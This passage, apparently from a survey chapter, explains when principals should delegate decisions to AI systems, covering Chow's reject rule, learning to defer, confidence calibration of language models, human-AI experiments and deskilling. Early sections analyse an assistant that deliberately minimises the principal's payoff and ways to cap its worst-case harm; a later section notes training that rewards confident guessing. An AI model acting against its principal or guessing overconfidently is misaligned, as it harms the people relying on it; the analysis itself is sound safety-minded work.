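Herrmann and colleagues point out that a principal can gain by delegating even to an assistant who tries to minimise the principal's payoff, if the worst option within the assistant's reach is better than the best option within the principal's. Their formal model makes it harder to see how greater reach could do harm when the assistant has accurate beliefs and shares the principal's aims. In the model, the decision-maker can decline any gamble without penalty, so such an assistant loses nothing by being offered a new one. In a real negotiation, walking away may cause a loss, which the principal should include in the payoffs.

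The paper also sketches a bandit version, in which a principal learns by trial which choice gives better results, but warns that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise. For large, one-off decisions, the principal has to rely on credences about the assistant's aims, with little evidence to support them.

### When a single expected value isn't enough

Fudenberg and Liang weight the best and worst cases instead of using such credences. Their principal can limit the information an AI system receives, and can also fix the share of each group that the system may treat, because a total is easier to check than the reasons for individual choices. In the earlier medical example, 40% of patients needed treatment, and a hostile system with full information could lower the payoff to −0.6 per patient. If the principal fixes the share treated at 40%, a helpful system still treats exactly the right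 patients, for a payoff of 0.4. At worst, a hostile system gives all of those treatments to patients who don't need them, for a payoff of −0.4. With a 60% weight on the best case, fixing the share raises the value of relying on the system from 0 to 0.08.

They also find that a cautious principal should rely on the system only for groups where treatment has about a one-half chance of helping, which is the break-even point. As the principal puts less weight on the worst case, relying on the system also becomes worthwhile for groups where treatment is more clearly good or bad.

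*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) proposes a different standard, under which misalignment is acceptable only if the risk of harm remaining after all alignment and safety measures is limited and justified, and if people can still revise their assessment of that risk. Using every available safety measure doesn't by itself make the remaining risk acceptable. A favourable expected payoff could help justify a risk, but it doesn't limit it. An assistant that gains 10 on each of 999 decisions in every 1,000 and loses 5,000 on the other gains 4.99 per decision on average, even though one error wipes out the gains from 500 good decisions. A principal who couldn't survive that loss would need to cap it before delegating, or assign it a payoff low enough to reflect ruin.

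## Delegating some cases and keeping others

A principal can delegate some cases and keep the rest. For example, a bank can let an AI system approve routine transactions and leave the doubtful ones to its staff. This can work better than giving every case to the system or every case to the staff, but someone has to sort the cases before knowing which answers are right.

### When to decline a case

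A machine that reads printed characters can either identify a character or leave it to a person. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for choosing between the two in papers from 1957 and 1970.

Let *q* be the probability that the assistant's best answer is right, *L* the cost of an error and *k* the cost of having a person review the case. If the person never makes mistakes, answering costs (1 − *q*) × *L* on average and declining costs *k*. The assistant should therefore answer when

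*q* > 1 − *k*/*L*.

If an error costs 100 and a review costs 20, the threshold for delegating a case is an 80% chance of a correct decision. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs Are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule, which sets this threshold, is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold a case is on. A case is delegated whether its probability is 88% or 96%, so rough estimates are good enough for cases far from the threshold.

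Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer is right with probability *h*, declining costs *k* + (1 − *h*) × *L*, and the threshold falls to *h* − *k*/*L*. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the assistant should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 70%. This is the basic rule for delegation applied to one case at a time, except that the principal pays for the person instead of the assistant. If the review cost varies between cases, as in the version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the threshold varies too.

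If the two kinds of error have different costs, the assistant needs two thresholds. In the earlier inspection example, a missed fault costs 100 and a false alarm costs 5. Suppose a perfect review costs 2. Passing an item with probability *p* of a fault costs 100*p* on average, and flagging it costs 5(1 − *p*), so the assistant should pass items with less than a 2% chance of a fault, flag those with more than a 60% chance, and send the rest to the reviewer.

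### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assumes the reviewer is equally reliable on every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives an example where this assumption leads to the wrong choice. A skin cancer AI system is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting these melanomas, the system should answer despite its low confidence.

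"Predict Responsibly: Improving Fairness and Accuracy by Learning to Defer" proposes *learning to defer*, which means training an AI system to choose between answering and passing the case to a person, so as to make their combined decisions as good as possible. The paper proves that training a system to decline cases at a fixed penalty is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case. In tests on partly simulated data, with decision-makers who were accurate, biased or inconsistent, the method improved the accuracy or fairness of the combined decisions.

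Many current methods build on Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Their method needs three inputs for each training case: a description, such as an X-ray image, the right answer, and the answer an expert gave. Training produces a *classifier*, which answers cases, and a *rejector*, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. The objective is to minimise

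P(case kept and classifier wrong) + P(case deferred and expert wrong).

The best rule is to defer a case to the expert when, on cases of that kind, the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer.

Minimising the number of errors directly is computationally hard, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as an extra possible answer. The system divides a total of 1 between the ordinary answers and deferral. For each training case, the penalty is

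−ln(share for the right answer) − ln(share for deferral),

where the second term applies only if the expert was right.

Suppose that, for one kind of X-ray, the two possible answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the expert is right 80% of the time. The average penalty is lowest when the shares for the two answers and deferral are in the ratio 0.7 : 0.3 : 0.8, which gives 39%, 17% and 44%. Deferral has the largest share, so the system defers. This is the right choice because the expert is right more often than the likelier answer, which is correct 70% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this penalty leads to the best rule if the system can represent any rule and has enough data.

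Real systems are more limited, and training the classifier without considering the expert can waste its capacity. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the problem with two groups of cases and a simple classifier that can't fit both. Suppose the expert is always right on group A, which makes up 60% of cases, and right half the time on group B. The classifier can reach 90% accuracy on one group but only 50% on the other. If it is trained alone, it will learn group A because that group is larger, even though the expert is already always right there. Even with perfect sorting, the combined accuracy will then be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. If it learns group B instead, the combined accuracy will be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96%.

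The system's estimate of the expert's accuracy can also be wrong. In the X-ray example, dividing the share for deferral by the sum of the other shares gives the correct figure, 0.44 / 0.56 ≈ 0.8. But the share for deferral can exceed one half, and the implied accuracy is then above 100%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lists corrections since 2022 for miscalibration, shortages of expert answers and other problems, as well as an extension to several experts.

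### Experts who tire and queues that grow

Most of these methods assume that an expert's reliability doesn't change over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues propose a system that learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes during a session and can adjust to the expert's recent results. They tested it on image classification, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. Combined accuracy was 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% with the standard method, and 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8% with the new one. With the annotators' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance. They also found gains on chest X-rays, but with a simulated radiologist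 whose changes in accuracy they had exaggerated to make the methods easier to compare. They have not tested the system with clinicians at work.

Reviewers also have limited time. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that passes doubtful questions to experts, who work through a queue. In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts complete a review in 35% of rounds.

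If reviews were instant, the system should send for review any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. The threshold is lower when answers have to wait. By the paper's formulas, in the final round it is 69% when the queue is empty and 35% when four questions are already waiting. The principal should therefore accept some answers when the queue is long that it would send for review when the queue is short.

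The system can check the model's answers only on the questions it defers, so if it starts accepting a certain kind of answer too early, it will never detect the mistake. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore assumes a low accuracy for each confidence level until enough reviews show otherwise. Mou and colleagues' system has the opposite problem. If it stops sending cases to a tired expert, it can't detect when the expert has recovered.

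According to *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024), an assistant that only gives advice should also be selective. Advice can improve an expert's judgment only by contradicting it, and experts need time to resolve the contradiction. Suppose an error on a yes-or-no question costs $100. The assistant is 70% likely to be right when it disagrees with the expert, who accepts its advice half the time. Giving the advice then saves an average of 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) × $100 = $20, so the assistant should withhold it if the time spent resolving the disagreement costs $25.

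### Why a less accurate assistant can be worth more

All of these rules require knowing which of the assistant's answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time on every case, and can use either of two AI systems. The first is right 85% of the time, but its confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right. The second is right 98% of the time on the half of cases where it reports high confidence and 62% of the time on the rest, or 80% overall.

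| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 80% |
| First AI system, all cases | 85% |
| Second AI system, all cases | 80% |
| Second AI system on its high-confidence half, person on the rest | 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 80% = 89% |

The gain over the person alone is the share of cases delegated multiplied by the AI system's accuracy advantage on those cases, here 0.5 × 18 = 9 points. Delegating every case to the first system gains only 5 points, because its advantage is 5 points on every case.

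*Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It differs from calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person is badly calibrated but has perfect sensitivity, so a principal who knew the pattern could reject every wrong answer.

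A common measure of sensitivity is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. At 0.5, confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and at 1 it separates them perfectly. The second AI system scores 0.78. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) explains that principals can often correct poor calibration afterwards by comparing past confidence with results, but that improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training.

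Li and Steyvers also calculate how much sensitivity is worth to a person who sees an AI system's answer and confidence. The person should follow the system when its answer, given its stated confidence, is more likely to be right than their own. Let *p* be the person's accuracy, the same on every case, and *a* the system's accuracy. Let *d* be the gap between the system's average confidence in right and wrong answers, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. If confidence follows a normal distribution on this scale, the combined accuracy is

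*p*[*a*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *a*)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *a*[1 − Φ(*r*)],

where *r* = (logit *p* − logit *a*)/*d* − *d*/2. Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The first term covers the cases where the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers those where they follow the system.

If the person and the system are each right 80% of the time, their combined accuracy is 83% with an AUROC of 0.65, 87% with 0.80 and 90% with 0.90. Sensitivity doesn't improve accuracy if the person is only guessing, because they should then always follow the system.

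### An experiment with coloured dots

Li and Steyvers tested these predictions on 110 people in the United States, who each completed 100 rounds online. In each round, they watched moving dots of four colours for three seconds, judged which colour was most common, and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could revise their own answer. They learned the right answer at the end of each round.

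Each person worked with one of five assistants, with between 21 and 23 people in each group.

| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUROC | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Among the four assistants with the same accuracy, those with higher sensitivity helped people more. The fifth assistant was 11 percentage points less accurate, but people who used it did significantly better than those who used any of the first three.

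People also made good use of the confidence ratings. With *p* set to the average accuracy before advice, the formula predicts 82% accuracy with the fourth assistant and 78% with the fifth, close to the actual results. However, people were consulting the assistant rather than delegating to it, the task was a simple visual one, and immediate feedback gave them 100 chances to learn what the assistant's confidence meant. Few doctors or managers get such quick feedback.

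### Whether language models know when they are wrong

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 33 language models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each in March and April 2026. For each question, the models gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The AUROC of these ratings ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to 0.81 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Confidence was most informative on applied and professional subjects (average AUROC 0.75) and least informative on formal reasoning and natural science (about 0.66 each).

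An overall score can hide large differences between subjects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall AUROC of 0.71, but 0.89 on applied subjects and 0.49 on natural science, no better than chance. A principal who used one confidence threshold for both would delegate science questions almost at random. However, profiles of individual models were mostly unreliable, because many models made too few errors in each subject for their sensitivity to be measured precisely.

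The format of the question also matters. Cacioli had tested 20 of the models by asking them to keep or withdraw each answer, and the results didn't predict how informative their stated confidence was. For example, DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.77. A principal should therefore test an assistant's confidence with the kind of question and the format they plan to use.

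Several recent models also give fairly accurate probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing among the four answers with 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 0.367. These scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration.

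Other 2026 models remain overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. In the simpler of two conditions, its average confidence in those answers was 98.5%, but only 83% were right. A principal could subtract about 16 points to correct the average, but still couldn't tell which answers were wrong unless the small differences between 90% and 100% were informative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition.

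Results on one task may not carry over to another. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.87 for one model, though it made few errors. Saketos and colleagues measured confidence differently, by having a model generate 20 answers to each question and counting how many agreed. Agreement helped predict whether an answer was right in mathematics but was almost useless on medical exam questions. One model was wrong on 21% of the medical questions where all 20 answers agreed, and its accuracy barely changed when fewer agreed. On these questions, a system that treated the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best learning algorithm.

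### How training changes confidence

Training can make a model more accurate but less calibrated. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that training with human feedback worsened GPT-4's calibration, possibly because such training tends to reward confident answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found a similar effect in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Training that rewarded only correct answers improved the model's accuracy but raised its calibration error on a mathematics test from 0.312 to 0.362.

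*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that rewarding a model only for right answers encourages it to guess. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average than admitting ignorance. An alternative is to have the model state its confidence and to reward calibration as well as correctness. For example, the reward could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true probability of being right, *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

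*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that some rewards lead to overconfidence and others to underconfidence. It also cites evidence that training for calibration alone can reduce accuracy. Training can also directly improve sensitivity, which is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.75 for small Qwen models after training designed to do this.

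A later version of a model can have a higher AUROC because it corrects the earlier version's errors or because it is less confident in those that remain, which makes them easier to catch. Cacioli compared successive models on questions that the earlier one had answered wrongly with high confidence. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected 35% of such errors by Opus 4.1, and its confidence was 8 points lower on those that remained. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of such errors by Gemma 3 27B but was almost as confident in the rest.

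### When sorting makes things worse

Confidence can stop predicting accuracy when the cases change. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, cites evidence that models' assessments of their own answers become less reliable on unfamiliar data. In the example with the person who is right 80% of the time, suppose the AI system's accuracy on the half of cases where it is most confident falls from 98% to 78%, while its confidence stays the same. Combined accuracy then falls from 89% to 79%, slightly below the person's own 80%.

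The principal may not notice a decline in the AI system's accuracy on the high-confidence cases, because nobody reviews them any more. One safeguard is to give the person a random 5% of these cases and record what the AI system would have answered. While the system is still right on 98% of them, this lowers the combined accuracy by only 0.05 × 0.5 × 18 = 0.45 points. The principal can detect a decline this way only if the right answers later become known.

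The example also assumes that the person is as accurate on the AI system's low-confidence cases as on the others. Saketos and colleagues point out that experts may also find low-confidence questions harder to review. Suppose the person's 80% accuracy is an average of 90% on the system's high-confidence half and 70% on the rest. The combined accuracy is then 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 70% = 84%, so the principal would do better to delegate everything to the system, which is right 85% of the time. Sorting is more accurate than delegating everything to the system only if the person is right on more than 72% of the cases they keep.

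Hard cases may also take longer to review, which could raise the cost of each review. If that cost rises from 20 to 30 in the example of Chow's rule with a perfect reviewer, the threshold falls from 80% to 70%, so the reviewer should receive fewer cases. Mou and colleagues note that fatigue may depend on case difficulty, but their simulations ignore this. Reviewers who see only hard cases could therefore tire faster than the simulations suggest.

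A person with the opposite strengths, right on 70% of the high-confidence half and 90% of the rest, would raise the combined accuracy to 94%. Their average across all cases is still 80%, so a test of overall accuracy would not distinguish them from the person who lowers the combined accuracy to 84%. Principals should test reviewers on the kinds of cases that the AI system will pass to them.

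## Experiments on people who take AI advice or delegate to AI

A principal who reads an assistant's opinion before choosing should do at least as well as one who delegates, but Good's theorem guarantees this only if the principal combines the advice correctly with what they already know. Experimenters can test whether people combine advice correctly by measuring how well the person alone, the AI system alone, and the person with the system's help perform the same task.

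### People with AI help compared with the better party alone

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and extracted 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' *g*. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size.

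People with AI help scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with help would beat about 74% of people without it. But leaving the whole task to the person or the AI system, whichever was better alone, gave scores that were on average 0.23 standard deviations higher than combining the two. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person saw the AI system's output and then made the final decision, so this is mainly a test of consultation.

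The result depended on who was better at the task, and on what kind of task it was.

| Experiments | People with AI help, compared with the better party alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person better than the AI system | +0.46 |
| AI system better than the person | −0.54 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended, such as a text | +0.19 |

The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. The gain when the person was better than the AI is much more certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.66.

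One experiment in the collection used the same design for different tasks, with an AI system that was right 73% of the time on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system's help, so they would have done better by accepting every answer it gave. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the system.

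"The better party alone" is a demanding standard because the experimenters learned which party was better by testing both, whereas a principal often has to choose before knowing which is better. The comparison is also slightly biased against combinations when the two parties are nearly equal, because the optimizer's curse inflates the higher of their two scores.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI help scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. The confidence interval for this loss, 0.18 to 0.52, overlaps heavily with the earlier one, 0.07 to 0.39, so there is little evidence that the loss has grown.

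Most experimenters never tested the AI system on its own, so the estimate of the loss relies on 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments. Without eight outlying experiments, the estimate shrinks to 0.20. AI agents did almost all the work of finding papers and extracting results. People checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI model's decisions about which papers to include after a full reading matched the original ones 83% of the time. Because the analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, it lags behind the newest AI models.

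Both analyses suggest that people and AI systems may do better when they divide the work. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI system in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better results by both standards. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because these experiments may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

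### People who choose what to delegate

Whoever divides the work has to know which cases to hand over. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues studied people who classified items with a more accurate AI system. The people and the system together did better than the system alone when the system chose which items to pass to people, but not when people chose which items to pass to the system.

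Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, cite this work as evidence that people delegate badly because they misjudge their own abilities. To see how much this can matter, suppose a person correctly identifies 95% of familiar images and 45% of unfamiliar ones, in equal numbers, for an average of 70%. An AI system identifies 77% of both kinds. If the person keeps the familiar images and delegates the unfamiliar ones, their combined accuracy is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 77% = 86%. If the person can't tell the two kinds apart and delegates half the images at random, it is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 77% = 73.5%, which is worse than the 77% they would get by delegating everything.

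A person who sorts a share *s* of each kind correctly has a combined accuracy of 61% + 25% × *s*. They must sort at least 64% of the images correctly to do better than full delegation.

To delegate to people, an AI system only has to identify which of its own answers are doubtful, as in the earlier example of sorting cases by its confidence. The people don't have to judge their own accuracy.

Erlei and colleagues ran a delegation experiment with 611 people online. Participants predicted how much water two fictional crops would need, given the hours of sunshine, the temperature and the wind speed. For the first crop, they received a useful hint that temperature makes no difference and wind speed matters a great deal. For the second, they had to work out the pattern themselves. They studied 20 past results alongside the AI system's predictions, then made 10 practice predictions with feedback.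 In 10 paid rounds, they made a prediction for each crop and decided whether to replace it with the system's, which they couldn't see.

In one of the groups whose AI system made the best possible predictions for both crops, participants were off by an average of 7.8 units on the easy crop and the system by 2.5. A perfect prediction earned 35 coins, minus one for each unit of error, so delegating an easy prediction would have earned participants about five more coins on average. They delegated only 46% of the easy predictions. They delegated 78% of the predictions for the hard crop, where their average error was 12.0.

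A third group had a system that was just as good on the easy crop but made large errors on the hard one. This group delegated only 35% of the easy predictions. Erlei and colleagues found a similar drop, from 52% to 41%, in groups where random shocks to the crops' needs were rarer but larger.

A principal with little evidence about an assistant can sensibly treat its errors on one task as a warning about a similar task. But these participants had seen the system's results for each crop over 30 rounds, which should have outweighed its errors on the other crop. The opposite pattern is even harder to defend. When the system made the best possible predictions for the hard crop but erred on the easy one, participants in the groups with rare shocks delegated more of the hard predictions, 82% compared with 71%.

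The experiment also supports the self-knowledge explanation. Among participants whose system made large errors on the easy crop, those who were more accurate than the system delegated only 10% to 20% of their easy predictions, while those who were less accurate delegated about 55%. On the hard crop, participants delegated less in response to errors, regardless of their own accuracy. Without the hint, they seemed unable to tell whether they were better than the system. Erlei and colleagues caution that a hint is a poor substitute for real expertise, and that professionals may know their own strengths better.

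But expertise does not always improve delegation. In an experiment on managing investment portfolios, Zhao and Gao (*Experts, Novices, and AI*, 2025) found that expertise helped people delegate effectively when uncertainty was high but hindered them when it was lower. Novices gained more than experts from delegating when uncertainty was low, but could lose more by delegating badly when it was high. An employer might therefore give novices a fixed rule about what to delegate when uncertainty is high, and watch for experts who delegate too little when it is low.

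### Radiologists who see an AI system's predictions

Professionals also have trouble using advice they can see. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw contextual information (facts about the case that the system did not have). The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI predictions did not, on average.

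The radiologists failed to benefit because, when updating their beliefs, they gave the AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Agarwal and colleagues report the same two errors in a revised version of August 2026.

They conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is best to assign each case in advance either to a radiologist or to the AI system, and rarely to a radiologist who has seen the system's prediction. They recommend this even though radiologists have information that the system lacks. A radiologist who works without the prediction still uses that information and can't misuse the prediction.

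In a 2025 follow-up, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a way to find the best arrangement without modelling how people form beliefs. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), the method assumes that a person's chance of being right depends only on how probable the AI signal makes each answer. This assumption usually fails when the person and the system share evidence, for example when both read the same X-ray.

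### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues modeled what happens when people treat overlapping evidence as independent. In their example, a disease affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of real cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. After one alarm, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. After two alarms from independent sources, it is 83%.

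Now suppose the doctor and the system both rely on the same image and always reach the same conclusion. The second alarm then provides no new evidence, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who thought the alarms were independent would put the chance at 83% and might order a dangerous treatment.

The harm is usually less extreme because the evidence overlaps only partly. In the main model, a person estimates an unknown quantity and tries to minimize the squared error. The person and the AI system each average a set of equally reliable clues, and some clues are in both sets. The person knows how reliable each average is but overlooks the overlap.

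The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance. Let *u* be the precision of the person's belief before seeing any clues, *h* the precision of the person's clues, *a* the precision of the system's clues, and *λ* the share of the system's clues that the person already has. With *T* = *u* + *h* + *a*, the expected squared error of a person who uses the advice is

1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*².

The first term is the error the person would have if none of the clues overlapped. The second is the penalty for overlap.

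Suppose *u* is 1 and each clue has a precision of 0.025. The person has 40 clues, so *h* is 1, and deciding alone gives an expected squared error of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The system has 20 clues, so *a* is 0.5 and *T* is 2.5, and the person already has 70% of them. The expected squared error with advice is 0.4 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 2.5² = 0.512, so the advice makes the person slightly less accurate.

| Clues the AI system has | Person alone | Person who overlooks the overlap | Person who allows for it | AI system alone |
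|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.512 | 0.486 | 0.667 |
| 40 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.444 |

A person who allows for the overlap has the lowest error in every row, which is consistent with Good's theorem. A person who overlooks it does best by deciding alone if the system has fewer than 32 clues, consulting the system if it has between 32 and about 42, and delegating to it if it has more.

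Amin and colleagues split the effect of advice into the gain from using it perfectly and the penalty for misusing it. In the middle row, perfect use would lower the error by 0.0405, but misuse adds back 0.0294, so the advice lowers the person's error by only 0.0111.

Advice always helps such a person when the overlap is below one half, however weak the system is, but a weak system does harm when the overlap is above one half. If the overlap in this example were above 75%, the person with advice would never have the lowest error of the three. It would be best to decide alone until the system became more accurate than the person, and then to delegate.

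In the model, the radiologists' two errors can also partly cancel out. If the person with a 20-clue system treats its estimate as half as precise as it really is, their error falls from 0.512 to 0.489, which is better than deciding alone. Teaching people to trust an AI system more without teaching them about shared evidence could therefore make their decisions worse.

Amin and colleagues argue that if AI systems keep drawing on the same pool of information, the share of overlap stays about the same as the systems improve, so delegation eventually becomes the best option. But this conclusion assumes that people never learn to allow for the overlap, and they leave measuring overlap in real professions to later work. They recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap, and training people to recognise shared evidence.

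### Following the AI system to avoid blame

People can also fail to use their own information even when they reason correctly. In *Working with AI*, Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024) model a decision-maker who cares about blame and credit as well as being right.

Suppose an employee inspects machines, 60% of which are sound. The inspector judges 80% of machines correctly, and an AI system gives its opinion first. Their errors are independent. The inspector gains 1 for a correct decision, loses 1 for a wrong one if the system was also wrong, and loses 3 for overruling a correct system, because the inspector then takes all the blame.

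If the system is right between 60% and 75% of the time, the inspector does best to report a fault only when both the inspector and the system detect one. When the system's accuracy is just below 75%, this rule gives the correct answer for 95% of sound machines and 60% of faulty ones, so the inspector is right 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81% of the time, which is more often than either the inspector or the system would be alone.

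Now suppose the system reports a fault but the inspector sees none. If the system is right 75% of the time, the odds that the machine is sound are

(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 2 to 1.

The employer would want the inspector to pass the machine. For the inspector, passing it is worth 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3, and agreeing with the system is worth 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1 = −1/3. If the system were even slightly more accurate, the inspector would prefer to agree with it, even though the machine would probably still be sound.

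Above this threshold, the inspector follows the system in every case, so the employer gets the same results as from delegating to the system, even though the inspector is nominally still consulting it. Accuracy falls abruptly from 81% to 75%, below what the inspector could achieve alone. It doesn't return to 81% until the system itself is right 81% of the time.

The drop disappears if the inspector loses the same amount for every wrong decision. The inspector would then start following the system at an accuracy of about 86%, where the system alone is as accurate as the two together. Employers can therefore prevent the drop by punishing errors made against the system's advice no more heavily than other errors.

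Too much credit for beating the system causes the opposite problem. In another of Lagziel and Tsodikovich's examples, the system is right 80% of the time and the decision-maker enjoys being right when the system is wrong. Once the decision-maker's own accuracy passes 75%, they ignore the system, and the accuracy of the final decisions again falls from 81% to 75%.

Lagziel and Tsodikovich proved these results for an idealised decision-maker and did not run an experiment. As evidence that such motives exist, they cite research on tennis umpires, who bear a significant psychological burden when an AI system overrules them. A principal who answers to nobody has less reason to avoid blame, so the model applies best to employees and professionals.

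### Losing the skill to decide alone

The calculations so far have treated the principal's own accuracy as fixed, but people may become less accurate if they stop practising. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2026 mostly measure performance while people have the AI system's help, so they cannot settle whether this happens. Vaccaro and colleagues also cite work by Bastani and colleagues, who found that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning in high-school mathematics.

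The best-known evidence from professionals is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system for detecting polyps. The study compared only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the system, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

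A gap of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study's design makes its cause uncertain. The study compared different patients at different times and had no control group of doctors who never used the system. A change in the mix of patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some or all of the decline. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect would grow or whether the doctors would recover with practice.

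If such losses are real, a principal should take them into account when deciding whether to delegate. Suppose a principal is right 80% of the time and an AI system 90%, but the system is sometimes unavailable. If relying on it lowers the principal's own accuracy to 74%, using it whenever possible is better than always deciding alone as long as it is available for more than 37.5% of decisions. The loss of skill matters much more when the system is only slightly more accurate than the principal or when the principal often has to decide without it.

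Loss of skill can also hide a bad decision to delegate. Suppose a principal who is right 80% of the time delegates to a system that is right only 78% of the time. After a year, the principal's accuracy has fallen to 74%, and a new comparison would show the system ahead by four points. The principal should instead compare the system with the 80% they could have maintained through practice, allowing for the time it would take to regain it.

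### Choosing between consulting and delegating

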